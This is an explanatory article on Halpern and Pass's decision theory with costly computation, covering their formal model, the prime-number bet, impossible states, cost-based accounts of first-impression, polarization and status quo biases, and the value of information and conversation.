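# Halpern and Pass's decision theory with costly computation

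## Choosing an algorithm instead of an action

In standard decision theory a person chooses an action, but in decision theory with costly computation the person chooses an algorithm, which then produces the action. The time or memory the algorithm uses counts against the payoff. Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass, computer scientists at Cornell University, presented the theory at a conference in 2010 and posted the text online in 2011 as *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*. They used it to explain some well-known biases in human judgement and to work out what information is worth to someone when thinking reduces their payoff.

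Their first example is a bet. Someone hands the decision maker a whole number and asks whether it is prime, meaning that only 1 and the number itself divide it. A right answer wins $1,000 and a wrong answer loses $1,000. The decision maker can also say "pass" and collect $1. Most people would answer for 7 or 12, and many would pass on a twelve-digit number with no obvious factor. (Fast tests for primality exist, so Halpern and Pass stipulate that the decision maker has no computer.)

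Passing on the hard numbers looks sensible, but standard decision theory doesn't account for it. In the form that the statistician Leonard Savage gave the theory in 1954, the decision maker assigns a probability to each way the world might be and a number, called a utility, to each outcome for how good it is. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities it could lead to, weighted by their probabilities, and the rational action is the one with the highest expected utility. A ticket that pays $10 if a fair coin lands heads has an expected value of $5, so someone who cares only about the average amount of money should buy it at $4 and refuse it at $6.

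The number 1,000,001 equals 101 × 9,901, so it is composite in every possible state of the world. Answering "not prime" therefore wins $1,000 with probability 1, which is $999 more than passing. The same reasoning applies to every other number, because one answer is always certain to be correct. The theory ignores the computation needed to find that answer, so it does not help a person who has not found the factor 101.

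Halpern and Pass had used the bet before, with different stakes. In their 2008 draft *Game Theory with Costly Computation*, a right answer wins $2, a wrong one loses $1,000 and giving up earns $1. Under traditional game theory, the player should still work out the answer however long the number is, even though the computers needed for a long enough number would cost far more than the extra dollar. The earlier stakes arguably make a better puzzle because they discourage guessing. When the player stands to win or lose $1,000, guessing beats giving up if the player is more than 50.05% confident, and "not prime" is a good guess about a large random number because most are composite. With $2 to win and $1,000 to lose, a guess has to be about 99.9% likely to be right before it beats the sure dollar.

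### Earlier work on the cost of thinking

The idea that a rational agent should count the cost of reasoning long predates Halpern and Pass's work. The AI researcher Eric Horvitz credits the statistician I. J. Good with first building that cost into a theory of how one ought to choose, in *Rational Decisions* (1952). Halpern and Pass quote Good's remark that "less good methods may therefore sometimes be preferred". In 1955, the economist Herbert Simon argued in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* that economists should replace "economic man" with a chooser who has only the computing capacity of real organisms. Simon proposed simplifying the problem. A person selling a house, for example, might settle on an acceptable price and take the first offer that reaches it. Halpern and Pass's decision maker still maximizes expected utility, but does so by choosing among algorithms, with the cost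 of running them included.

Two game theory papers from the 1980s are closer to Halpern and Pass's model. Both concern the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better in any single round by betraying the other, though both would gain if both cooperated. Abraham Neyman, in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985), limited how complicated a player's strategy could be, with no penalty for complexity within the limit. Rubinstein (1986), in *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, penalized complexity instead. Rubinstein's players choose a finite automaton, a simple machine with a fixed number of internal states, and each state counts slightly against them. This penalty only breaks ties between machines with the same average payoff, so a player will use as large a machine as it takes to raise that average.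 Rubinstein did not count the computation needed to find the best machine, and neither do Halpern and Pass in their basic model.

Halpern and Pass generalized Rubinstein's idea of charging for complexity. Their machines are Turing machines, which can carry out any algorithm. The cost depends on both the machine and its input, since a program may finish at once on one number and run for hours on the next. This cost can outweigh the payoff, so a fast, sloppy method can beat a slow, exact one.

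Halpern and Pass worked this out for games first. Their first draft dates from April 2007, an extended abstract appeared in 2010, and the *Journal of Economic Theory* published the final version, *Algorithmic rationality*, in 2015. Some standard results about games no longer hold when computation has a cost, and the 2014 manuscript of *Algorithmic Rationality* shows this with rock-paper-scissors. In the ordinary game, both players choose at random with equal odds, and neither can gain by changing. If a program that randomizes costs more than one that always makes the same move, each player would rather switch to a fixed move. But every fixed move loses to some other, so the game has no equilibrium.

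The decision theory is the one-player case of this framework. It appeared in *Principles of Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, edited by Lin, Sattler and Truszczynski (2010), the proceedings of the twelfth conference on knowledge representation, held in Toronto in May. A single player has no opponent to reason about, but may not know what each machine costs to run. Halpern and Pass assume for simplicity in the game paper that players know these costs, and they drop that assumption in the decision paper.

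*Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (2014), an article in *Topics in Cognitive Science* by Halpern, Pass and their Cornell colleague Lior Seeman, reviews the 2010 theory and reuses much of the 2010 paper's text. It explains some parts of the model more fully than the original did. It then turns to a second approach, in the tradition of Neyman, that models people as automata with a limited number of states.

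### The formal model

A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer. It follows a finite table of rules, reading and writing symbols on a tape one step at a time. For every procedure a computer can carry out, there is a Turing machine that does the same, so choosing a Turing machine means choosing an algorithm. The machine starts from an input, which Halpern and Pass call the decision maker's type, a term from game theory for what a player knows at the outset. In the bet, the type is the number on offer.

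A computational decision problem is then a list of eight things, written (*S*, *T*, *A*, Pr, ℳ, *C*, *O*, *u*):

- *S* is the set of states, the ways the world might be.
- *T* is the set of types, the inputs that the decision maker might receive.
- *A* is the set of actions. In the bet there are three, coded as 0 for "not prime", 1 for "prime" and 2 for "pass".
- Pr gives a probability to each pair of a state and a type. It covers pairs because the input may itself be evidence about the state.
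- ℳ is the set of machines that the decision maker can choose among.
- *C* is the complexity function. For a machine, a state and a type, it returns a whole number, the cost of that run.
- *O* is the output function. For the same three things, it returns the action that the machine produces.
- *u* is the utility function. It depends on the state, the type, the action and the complexity.

Without ℳ, *C* and *O*, and with a utility that ignores complexity, this is an ordinary decision problem, in which the decision maker compares actions. With them, the decision maker compares machines. The expected utility of a machine *M* is

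EU(*M*) = Σ Pr(*s*, *t*) · *u*(*s*, *t*, *O*(*M*, *s*, *t*), *C*(*M*, *s*, *t*)),

where the sum runs over all pairs of a state *s* and a type *t*. To compute it, take one such pair, look up what the machine would output there and what the run would cost, and read off the utility of that output at that cost. Multiply by the probability of the pair, do the same for every other pair, and add up. The best machine is the one with the highest total.

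Halpern and Pass deliberately leave the definition of complexity largely open. It can be the number of steps the machine takes, the memory it uses, the size of its program, or how hard the algorithm is to think of. Utility doesn't have to be payoff minus cost either, although it takes that form in their examples. This makes the framework very flexible, but it also means the framework yields no prediction until somebody specifies what is costly and by how much.

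### Impossible states

In this list, *C* and *O* depend on the state, which is odd. A machine's output on a given input and the number of steps it takes are mathematical facts, so one might expect both functions to need only the machine and the input.

Halpern and Pass let a machine's running time and output depend on the state because the decision maker does not know them. Someone who has written a primality test but never run it on large numbers may be unsure whether it will finish within the hour. Expected-utility theory represents this uncertainty by assigning probabilities to states in which the running time differs. If the decision maker thinks the test has a 2/3 chance of finishing in time, the model needs states with a total probability of 2/3 in which it does, and others in which it does not. Uncertainty about a machine's output is represented the same way.

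The state also captures uncertainty about the numbers themselves, such as whether a given number is prime. In the 2014 article, Halpern and colleagues add a function, Prime(*s*, *t*), which equals 1 if the number *t* counts as prime in state *s* and 0 if it does not. Suppose the decision maker thinks 1,000,001 is as likely to be prime as not. She then assigns half of her probability to states in which Prime is 1 for that number. These states are impossible, because 1,000,001 equals 101 × 9,901. Philosophers call them impossible worlds, and the logician Jaakko Hintikka defended their use in 1975 for much the same purpose, to describe the beliefs of people who do not see everything that follows from what they know.

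Allowing impossible states lets the decision maker be uncertain about the prime bet again. But unlike ordinary states, impossible states need not obey arithmetic, so the definition does not require the decision maker's beliefs about different numbers to be consistent with one another.

### The prime bet in numbers

Halpern and Pass work through a version of the bet with smaller stakes. The input is a number below 2^40, roughly a trillion. A right answer is worth 10 and passing is worth 1. Running a machine for more than 2^20 steps, about a million, reduces the payoff by 10, while a shorter run does not reduce it, so 2^20 steps is in effect a hard deadline. Halpern and Pass do not give a payoff for a wrong answer, so the calculations below use −10, because the win and loss were equal in the original bet.

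Suppose the decision maker knows a primality test that is always correct and believes it has a 2/3 chance of finishing before the deadline. Three machines are worth comparing.

| Machine | Test would finish in time (chance 2/3) | Test would run over (chance 1/3) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass at once | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Run the test to the end | 10 | 10 − 10 = 0 | about 6.7 |
| Run the test, but pass at the deadline | 10 | 1 | 7 |

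The best algorithm sometimes gives up, so it gives the right answer less often than the second, which never errs. It still earns more, because the last stretch of computing costs more than the answer is worth. This is true for any chance *q* of finishing in time below 1, not just 2/3. Running to the end earns 10*q*, while stopping at the deadline earns 1 + 9*q*.

Passing at once is never the best choice under these numbers unless *q* is zero, because the first million steps are free. To describe someone who passes as soon as they see the number, the complexity function has to charge for trying. If there is a fixed charge for starting the test, passing at once becomes the best of the three when that charge exceeds 9*q*, which is 6 in the example.

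The payoff for a wrong answer doesn't affect the table, because none of the three machines ever gives one, but it matters for machines that guess. If the decision maker thinks the number is equally likely to be prime or composite, guessing at once earns 0 on average, which is worse than passing. But fewer than 4% of the numbers below 2^40 are prime. If each of them is equally likely to be the input, a machine that prints "not prime" without examining the input earns about 9.25 on average, more than any machine in the table. Halpern and Pass point this out. The bet is hard only for someone who expects primes to turn up much more often, perhaps because whoever sets the questions picks difficult numbers.

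### Choosing before or after seeing the number

To give definite answers, the model must also specify whether the decision maker picks the machine before or after learning the input. In ordinary decision theory, this timing makes no difference. A plan there is a table with one action for each possible input, and the best table has the best action in every row, so the decision maker takes the same action whether they fill in the whole table beforehand or only the row that comes up.

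Once running time counts, choosing an algorithm is no longer equivalent to choosing the best action for each input separately. For any given number, there is a very fast machine that correctly says whether it is prime. It simply prints "prime" or "not prime", whichever is right for that number, and stops without doing any arithmetic. But nobody can combine these machines into one that answers instantly for all inputs, because the combined machine would have to work out which answer to print, which is the original problem.

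In an example from the *Algorithmic Rationality* manuscript, a player must say whether a random odd number between 2^100 and 2^101 is prime, or pass. A right answer is worth 2, a wrong one −1,000 and a pass 1. Printing a fixed answer doesn't reduce the payoff, but testing the number reduces it by 2, which cancels the reward for a right answer. A player who must choose a machine before seeing the number should choose the one that always passes. Yet if the number is prime, the best machine for that number is the one that prints "prime" at once, for a payoff of 2. So the best machine overall is not the best machine for the input that turned up, which cannot happen in the standard theory.

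One response is to require the agent to choose a machine before seeing the input, and Halpern and Pass mostly do this in their work on games. The machine then has to do reasonably well across all possible inputs, and there may be no efficient machine that does.

The other response is to let the decision maker choose after seeing the number, but without knowing whether it is prime. This relies on impossible states, such as those in which 1,000,001 is prime. Somebody looking at that number can choose the machine that immediately prints "not prime", which is the right answer, but can't tell that this machine is right and the one that immediately prints "prime" is wrong. If this person assigns probability one half to states in which the number is prime, the "not prime" machine has an expected utility of 0 under the payoffs in the table, compared with 1 for passing and 7 for running the test and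 stopping at the deadline.

Halpern and Pass hold that whether someone should choose an algorithm before or after seeing the input depends on the application. A programmer writing a routine for other people to use has to choose before seeing any inputs. Someone given a particular number chooses after seeing it, and which choices are sensible depends on how much they already know about that number.

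## Three biases explained by the cost of thinking

Halpern and Pass use the model to explain three habits that look irrational. People give too much weight to what they hear first, people who hear the same evidence can end up further apart, and people tend to stick with what they already have. In all three cases, the person they model maximizes expected utility without making any mistakes, and the bias comes from the cost of reading or analysing information.

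### First impressions

Psychologists have found that people put too much weight on early evidence, and that many stop taking in new evidence once they feel sure enough. Halpern and Pass model this with a guessing game. A hidden bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The decision maker's type is a sequence of signals, each of which independently matches the bit with probability ρ > 1/2. They read some of the signals, in order, and then guess the bit. The payoff is 1 for a right guess and 0 for a wrong one, minus *c* for each signal read, where *c* represents the effort of, say, reading a newspaper article.

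If *c* is above zero, reading has to stop at some point. By the Chernoff bound, the chance that most of the signals are wrong shrinks exponentially as their number grows. Further reading can raise the payoff by at most this chance of error, so once that chance falls below *c*, even one more signal costs more than it could add.

Halpern and Pass omit the details and give no numbers, so the figures below were calculated for this report, with ρ = 0.7 and *c* = 0.02.

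| Reading rule | Signals read, on average | Chance of a right guess | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read 1 | 1 | 70.0% | 0.680 |
| Read 3 | 3 | 78.4% | 0.724 |
| Read 5 | 5 | 83.7% | 0.737 |
| Read 7 | 7 | 87.4% | 0.734 |
| Stop when one answer leads by 2 | 3.4 | 84.5% | 0.776 |
| Stop when one answer leads by 3 | 6.4 | 92.7% | 0.799 |
| Stop when one answer leads by 4 | 9.3 | 96.7% | 0.780 |

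Among the fixed numbers, five is best. Going from three signals to five adds 0.053 to the chance of being right and costs 0.04, while going from five to seven adds only 0.037 for the same price. (Even numbers are never worth it. A second signal, for example, can only agree with the first or cancel it out, so it doesn't improve the guess.)

Halpern and Pass simplify by having the reader stop after a "fixed" number of signals. Someone committed to reading five has to read the last two even when the first three agree and the majority can't change, and after a three-two split has to guess with only 70% confidence. Reading until one answer leads by three is better. The framework allows this, because a machine's cost can vary with its input. The economics paper *Selective Memory Equilibrium* describes a classic problem of this kind from the statistician Abraham Wald, in which someone pays to observe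 a noisy signal and stops once sufficiently certain. Only a rule like this fits the finding that people stop listening when they feel sure.

The model explains why people ignore late evidence, but not why they would underweight evidence they have already read. In the model, every signal the decision maker reads counts equally, so someone who reads five signals would make the same guess if those five came in a different order. The model therefore doesn't explain why a juror would listen carefully to ten witnesses and still give more weight to the first two.

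### Belief polarization

Wilson (2003) describes the best-known experiment on polarization, from 1979, in *Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing*. The psychologists Lord, Ross and Lepper showed supporters and opponents of capital punishment the same series of studies on whether it deters crime. Afterwards, both groups held their original views more strongly.

Halpern and Pass derive this from the same reading cost by letting two people start with different beliefs. Suppose both use the lead-of-three rule. One has already seen a signal for 1 and starts at +1, and the other has seen a signal for 0 and starts at −1. Both are then offered the signals 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0.

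| | Start | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | +1 | +2 | +3, stops | | | | |
| Second person | −1 | 0 | +1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3, stops |

The first person stops after two signals, 92.7% sure that the bit is 1. The second reads all six and ends up 92.7% sure that it is 0. If the first had also read all six, they would have finished at −1 and −3, and both would lean towards 0. Neither has reasoned badly. The first person stopped when reading more was, on average, not worth its cost, and the unread signals happened to favour 0.

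The result depends on the order of the evidence. If the four 0s come first, both people stop at −3 and agree. If the signals alternate, neither person reaches a lead of three. With the same starting points and a long random stream of signals, the two end up on opposite sides about 15% of the time. So the model shows that rational people can polarize, but not that polarization should be the usual result of sharing evidence. The explanation also requires someone to stop reading. The participants in the 1979 experiment saw the same studies, so it applies to them only if some of them stopped taking in what the studies said.

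### Status quo bias

The evidence for the third bias that Halpern and Pass cite comes from health insurance at Harvard University. Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, looked at 9,185 employees enrolled in eight plans in 1986. (Halpern and Pass describe them as professors and date the paper to 1998.) In 1980 there had been only four plans, and 62% of enrollees were in one of them, Blue Cross/Blue Shield. Samuelson and Zeckhauser compared people who had first enrolled in 1985 or 1986, and so had no old plan to stick to, with people of the same age who had enrolled before 1980. This is the share of each group in the standard Blue Cross plan:

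| Age | New enrollees | Enrolled before 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| 21–31 | 6.4% | 27.4% |
| 32–41 | 12.4% | 33.0% |
| 42–51 | 22.7% | 43.1% |
| 52–61 | 24.7% | 50.0% |

Only about 3% of employees switched plans in a typical year. It would have taken more than ten times as many transfers as in 1986–87 to bring existing members' choices close to those of newcomers.

One of Samuelson and Zeckhauser's explanations for status quo bias is that analysing the options is itself a choice, and may not be worth the effort for someone who already has a decent plan. In Halpern and Pass's model of this, the machine determines how many alternatives to analyse, and the person must then choose one of those or keep the current plan, which they already know from experience.

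In an example with invented numbers, the current plan is worth 6, and each alternative is equally likely to be worth 4 or 10. Analysing a plan costs 1. The person also incurs a set-up cost of 0.7 for every alternative on the menu before analysing any of them.

With one alternative, analysis leads to a plan worth 10 half the time and back to the current plan otherwise, for an average of 8. Subtracting the cost of 1.7 leaves 6.3, so it pays to look. With three alternatives, the set-up cost is 2.1. The best way to search is to analyse one plan at a time and stop at the first that is worth 10, which gives an average of 9.5 after analysing 1.75 plans. That leaves 5.65, so the enrolled person stays put. A newcomer facing the same three plans has nothing to fall back on, searches in the same way, and finds a plan worth 10 seven times out of eight. (If people have to fix the number of plans to analyse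 in advance, the enrolled person still stays put and the newcomer analyses two.)

Halpern and Pass let the set-up cost grow with the menu because Samuelson and Zeckhauser had found that more options can strengthen status quo bias. That finding comes from 486 students' answers to questionnaires about hypothetical decisions. According to the equation fitted to those answers, describing one of two equally popular options as the status quo raises its share from 50% to 59%. With four equally popular options, the share rises from 25% to 38.5%, a much larger relative gain.

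Adding plans makes people less willing to search only because the set-up cost grows with the number of plans. If that cost stayed at 0.7, searching among three alternatives would be worth 7.05, and more plans would encourage search.

Some of the evidence points to a cost of thinking. When Blue Cross added a cheaper plan with higher deductibles in 1985, 466 members of the standard plan moved to it, while few moved to the unfamiliar new plans. The cheaper plan was presumably easier to assess for people who already knew Blue Cross. But it also let them keep their choice of doctor, so the move may reflect the cost of switching more than the cost of thinking.

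The questionnaires are harder to explain this way. The students had a description of every option, whether or not one was labelled as the status quo, and switching was mostly free. Samuelson and Zeckhauser thought that a cost of analysis might matter in a couple of the questions but that it could not explain the overall pattern. They also discuss psychological causes such as loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains.

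Their data on university pensions raise another problem. Each year, members could change how they split their contributions between two funds at no charge, but only 28% of those surveyed had ever done so. This would make sense if people had analysed the choice carefully once and then relied on the result. But only one in three called their original split an informed choice, and one in four called it a guess. For these people, the analysis may not have been worth the effort even the first time. The framework allows that too, which makes it hard to see what behaviour would count against it.

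### Limited memory as a rival explanation

The first two biases can also arise when reading takes no effort but memory is limited. In Wilson's model, a person receives signals about a fixed fact, as in the guessing game, and has to make a decision at an unpredictable time. The person has only a fixed number of memory states, which can be pictured as positions in a row. A signal for one answer moves the person one step right, and a signal for the other moves them one step left.

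Wilson found that when the decision is likely to be far off, the best rule is to leave the two end positions only very rarely. The person has the best information in those positions, so it is good to be in one of them when the decision comes. But if the person never left, an unlucky run of early signals would determine the decision permanently.

Keeping track of a lead of up to three takes seven positions, from −3 to +3. By Wilson's formulas, with signals that are right 70% of the time, someone who never leaves the end positions decides correctly 92.7% of the time, the same rate as the reader who waits for a lead of three. When reading is free, it is better to leave the end positions occasionally. Someone who does so at the best, very low rate is right about 99.4% of the time in the limit of a very long wait.

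The 2014 article by Halpern and colleagues shows how this leads to polarization. Take two automata with positions 0 to 4, where 0 stands for the firmest belief that the world is "good" and 4 for the firmest belief that it is "bad". The world is in fact bad. The first automaton starts at 1 and the second at 2. Early evidence happens to favour "good", so they move to 0 and 1. Later evidence favours "bad", but the first automaton is now in an end position and almost certainly stays there, while the second climbs to 4. The first therefore decides on "good" and the second on "bad". (The article's text has these two decisions the wrong way round.)

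Halpern and Pass consider their account simpler than Wilson's, since her analysis is complex and holds only in the limit. The two accounts also make different predictions. In Halpern and Pass's account, a person stops reading when it takes too much effort, so later signals can't change their mind. Wilson's decision maker eventually leaves the end position and, over a long enough sequence, gives too much weight to the *latest* evidence instead of the first. Written notes should reduce a bias that comes from poor memory, but would do little for someone who found the evidence too tiresome to read.

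The published version of Wilson's paper, *Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing* (2014), applies the model to confirmation bias and polarization, among other behaviours. Jehiel and Steiner (2021) also derive confirmation bias from limited memory, in a model where people can receive as many signals as they like but remember only a few. Maechler, Soni and Stocker (2026) report a similar result for artificial neural networks in *Recurrent neural networks with imperfect memory show confirmation bias*.

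Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2012), in *I'm Doing as Well as I Can*, adapted the automata to a changing world. In each round the decision maker chooses between a safe action with a payoff of 0 and a risky one with a positive payoff only in good conditions. Signals about the conditions arrive only after risky actions, so someone who always plays safe learns nothing about them.

Their automaton is simple enough for a person to follow. In its lowest state it takes the safe action, but it occasionally moves up a state to try the risky action again. In every other state it takes the risky action, moves up after a strong good signal, moves down after a strong bad one, and ignores weaker signals. It has to leave its end states more readily than Wilson's automaton does, because it must respond when conditions change.

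The 2014 article reports simulations in which the risky action yields 1 in good conditions and −1 in bad ones, and conditions flip with probability 0.001 per round. An automaton with five states averaged more than 0.4 per round, and one with two states averaged more than 0.15. A player who always knew the conditions would average 0.5, because conditions are good half the time, and one who acted at random would average 0.

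So a very crude method can do nearly as well as full knowledge, at least when the world changes slowly. The automaton also mixes inertia with occasional exploration, as did the model that best predicted people's choices in a contest run by Erev, Ert and Roth. In a follow-up paper, *Bounded Rationality in Las Vegas* (2020), Liu and Halpern found that small automata choosing among slot machines also show human-like biases, including an optimism bias and a negativity bias.

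### Can a suitable cost explain anything?

Halpern and colleagues point out that one can turn a limit on memory into a cost by setting the cost of states so that the decision maker picks a particular automaton. This flexibility is convenient, but it also leads to the most serious objection to explaining biases this way, which is that any behaviour counts as rational under some choice of costs.

In their game theory paper, Halpern and Pass themselves raise the objection that any strategy a machine can carry out is the best one to follow, whatever the other players do, if every other strategy is made costly enough. By the same reasoning, an employee who keeps a terrible health plan for thirty years is rational if the cost of looking at another plan is high enough.

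Halpern and Pass reply that people do keep using strategies they know are not the best, because switching is a bother, so a model with switching costs describes something real. That seems true, but it doesn't tell us when the cost is high enough to matter. They also argue that the choice of specific, plausible costs, such as a charge for memory or for randomizing, restricts behaviour, and we can test those costs.

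Halpern and Pass propose a test using the repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known number of rounds. Suppose one player uses tit for tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the other player's last move. The best reply is to cooperate until the final round and then betray, which gains 2 points. But this requires keeping track of the round number. If future points count for less than present ones, the gain from the final betrayal is small in a long game. With a discount of 10% per round, it is worth about 0.24 after 20 rounds and 0.01 after 50. A slight cost of remembering the round number then makes tit for tat the best reply to itself, and both players cooperate throughout.

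Halpern and Pass suggest giving players a counter that shows how many rounds remain, and note that competitive swimmers use lap counters. If people behave differently with the counter, that would suggest that remembering the round number takes mental effort. The test is a good one because its result could count against the theory. But a change in behavior would not be conclusive, since a visible countdown might also make players think about the ending when they otherwise wouldn't.

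The reading model can be tested in a similar way. In the example with ρ = 0.7, multiplying the prize by ten while leaving the cost of reading unchanged raises the best stopping point from a lead of three to a lead of six. So if reading costs cause the first-impressions bias, the bias should shrink when the stakes go up, by an amount we can predict after estimating *c* from behaviour at low stakes. Halpern and colleagues expect that experiments can test the complexity function and encourage others to look for suitable cost models.

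Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021) replicated Samuelson and Zeckhauser's questionnaires in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, which gives some indirect evidence on the cost of thinking. They put four of the original scenarios to two groups of just over 300 Americans each. They found a clear status quo bias in decisions about a safety budget, an investment portfolio and a job offer, but little or none in the choice of a car's colour.

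Buyers can change the colour with a word to the dealer and have hardly anything to analyse, so a theory based on costs would predict roughly this result. But Xiao and colleagues list other possible reasons for it. People tend to have clear preferences about colours, and the buyers in the scenario did not yet own the car, so loss aversion would have had little effect. The experiments did not vary these factors separately, so they could not show which of them mattered.

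## What information, conversation and faster computers are worth

In these models, reading an article or studying a health plan takes effort, so people have to judge whether the information is worth it. Decision theory already has a measure of the value of information. Halpern and Pass adapt it to account for the effort of thinking, then extend it to conversations and faster computers.

### The ordinary value of information

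Suppose an investor can buy either a bond or a stock. The stock yields a utility of 3 in good conditions, which have probability 2/3, and −4 in bad conditions, which have probability 1/3. The bond yields 1 in either case. The stock's expected utility is (2/3) · 3 − (1/3) · 4 = 2/3, so the investor buys the bond.

Now suppose the investor can find out the conditions before buying. The investor will buy the stock if conditions are good and the bond if conditions are bad, for an average utility of (2/3) · 3 + (1/3) · 1 = 7/3. The value of the information is the improvement, 7/3 − 1 = 4/3. If the utilities are amounts of money, this is the most the investor should pay for the information.

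Information has value here only because it might change what the investor does. If the stock yielded 2 in bad conditions, the investor would buy it either way, so learning the conditions would be worth nothing.

### The locked safe

This measure can fail when information makes a problem easier to solve. Halpern and Pass imagine a safe containing a secret, a whole number from 1 to 1,000. Learning it is worth $1,000,000, and the decision maker thinks each number equally likely. The safe's combination is a 40-digit binary number. How much should the decision maker pay for the first 20 digits?

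By the ordinary calculation, the digits are worth nothing, because they don't change anyone's beliefs about the secret. Each number still has a probability of 1 in 1,000. But the digits cut the number of possible combinations from 2^40 (about a trillion) to 2^20 (about a million), so someone with time for a million tries would pay a great deal for them.

Suppose each try takes one step and the decision maker has time for 2^20 steps. Without the digits, the chance of opening the safe is 2^20/2^40, or about one in a million, which makes the attempt worth about $0.95. With the digits, success is certain, so they are worth about $999,999.05.

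Most of this value comes from the last few digits. Each extra digit halves the number of combinations left and so doubles the chance of success. The first ten digits are worth about $976 together, and the next ten about $999,000. A twenty-first digit would be worth nothing, because the decision maker would already have time to try every remaining combination.

The safe is arguably not the best example, because an ordinary decision problem can give the same answer. The combination is a plain unknown fact, like the weather, and the actions could be lists of up to 2^20 combinations to try. The new theory is needed more when the unknown fact is mathematical, such as whether a program gives correct answers.

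### The value of computational information

The model can cover such facts because its states also determine what every machine outputs and how long it runs. Learning that a program is always right, or always fast, is therefore like learning anything else about the state. In the notation used earlier for expected utility, the value of computational information is

E[ sup EU(*M* | *q*) ] − sup EU(*M*).

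- *q* is what the decision maker learns. Formally it is a cell, one of the groups into which the possible news divides the states. In the safe example, there is a cell for each possible set of first 20 digits.
- EU(*M* | *q*) is the expected utility of machine *M*, including the cost of running it, after the decision maker has updated their probabilities on *q*.
- sup, short for supremum, is the highest value that the machines in ℳ reach or approach. It replaces "maximum" because ℳ may be infinite. If there were machines worth 9, 9.9, 9.99 and so on, none would be best, but the supremum would be 10.
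- E averages over the cells, weighted by how likely each one is.
- The last term is the best the decision maker can do without the news.

This value is never negative, because the decision maker can always keep the machine they would have used anyway.

The formula accounts for the computation a machine uses when it runs, but not the computation needed to work out which machine is best given the news. Suppose a note gives the combination of the safe in a cipher that only an enormous computation could break. The note determines the combination, so for each possible note there is a machine that enters the right combination at once. If the decision maker's probabilities are consistent with mathematics, the formula values the note at almost $1,000,000, even though the decision maker can't decipher it.

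One way to avoid this is to include impossible states, in which the cipher hides some other combination. Another is to use a variant of the formula that Halpern and Pass also give. In it, the decision maker must choose one machine before the news arrives, and that machine takes the news as input, so it would have to break the cipher itself. They think this variant usually fits less well, since people may be willing to think hard after they learn something, but it seems the better choice for news that is difficult to interpret.

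### What a perfect prime test is worth

Halpern and Pass next consider the value of being told a perfect test for primes, in the bet on numbers below 2^40 where a right answer earns 10 and passing earns 1. The decision maker considers only machines that finish before the deadline, so running time doesn't reduce the payoff. The decision maker is sure that one of these machines is always right but doesn't know which. Being told would let them earn 10 every time, so the information is worth 10 minus what they could expect to earn without it.

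If primes and composites are equally likely, Halpern and Pass expect the best available method to earn little more than 1, which makes the test worth close to 9. If every number below 2^40 is equally likely, the test is worth little, because always answering "not prime" already earns nearly 10.

Both results depend on the unspecified penalty for a wrong answer. The table shows how much a perfect test is worth to someone who could otherwise only guess or pass.

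| Loss from a wrong answer | Primes and composites equally likely | All numbers below 2^40 equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 9 | 9 |

With no penalty for a wrong answer, guessing at even odds earns 5, so the test adds only 5. Once the penalty reaches 8, passing is at least as good as guessing, and the test is worth 9. If the penalty is above about 17, always saying "not prime" is risky enough that the test is worth more than 1 even when all numbers are equally likely.

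The figure of 9 also assumes that the decision maker has no useful test of their own. Dividing by the 168 primes below 1,000 should fit within a million steps, and it identifies about 95% of the composites below 2^40. Someone who did this and passed on every remaining number would never be wrong, and would earn about 5.3 on average when primes and composites are equally likely. A perfect test would then be worth at most 4.7, whatever the penalty for a wrong answer. The value is close to 9 only if the composites are hard to identify, such as products of two large primes.

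The decision maker might instead learn only whether one particular machine is a perfect test. If they would pass without this information, and would still pass after learning that the machine is not perfect, the information is worth 9 times the probability that the machine is perfect. At a probability of 10%, it is worth 0.9.

### Horvitz's value of computation

Horvitz's "value of computation" sounds similar but serves a different purpose, which is to decide whether to keep computing. *Principles and applications of continual computation* (Horvitz, 2001) defines it as the change in the net expected value of a system's behaviour when the system spends more computing time on improving a result. It equals the expected value of the improved result minus the value of the current result and the cost of the extra time.

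Suppose a navigation program has found a 40-minute route, and another minute of searching has a 50% chance of finding a 36-minute one. The search saves two minutes on average and takes one, so its value is one minute and the program should continue. If the chance were only 10%, the value would be −0.6 minutes and the program should stop.

Horvitz had already separated the benefit of a computation from its cost in 1987, in *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*. For a doctor using a diagnostic program, the benefit is better information about the patient. The costs include the delay in treatment and the difficulty of understanding the reasons for the program's recommendations.

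In the safe example, Horvitz's measure applies to each try. Before subtracting the cost of making it, the first try is worth about a ten-thousandth of a cent if the decision maker knows no digits, and about 95 cents if they have learned 20. Halpern and Pass measure the value of the digits, by comparing the best plan with the digits to the best plan without them.

Halpern and Pass suggest that their framework could provide formal foundations for Horvitz's work. Icard's *The Algorithmic Mind* (2014) also analyses reasoning about one's own reasoning in terms of the value of information.

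### The value of conversation

So far the decision maker has received information without asking for it. In a conversation they also choose what to say, and what they say can depend on earlier replies. Halpern and Pass therefore let the decision maker choose an interactive machine, which exchanges messages with an informant and then takes an action. The informant is also a machine, and its input is the true state of the world.

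The value of conversation is the expected utility of the best machine when it can talk to the informant, minus the expected utility of the best machine when the informant is silent. The decision maker chooses the machine before the conversation starts. The same machine composes the messages, interprets the replies and acts on them, and its expected utility accounts for the computation all this takes.

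In their first example, someone picks a number from 1 to 100 at random, and the decision maker earns 100 for guessing it. A blind guess earns 1 on average. If an informant will answer seven yes/no questions, the decision maker can ask whether the number is above 50, then whether it is above 75 or 25, halving the range each time. Seven questions can separate 2^7 = 128 possibilities, so they always identify the number, and the conversation is worth 100 − 1 = 99. Six questions would leave one or two candidates, and the decision maker would earn 64 on average, so the conversation would be worth 63.

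Halpern and colleagues explain in their 2014 review that the point of a conversation is to ask questions that depend on what came before. The decision maker in this example doesn't need to do that, because they could write the possible numbers in binary and ask for each of the seven digits with questions prepared in advance.

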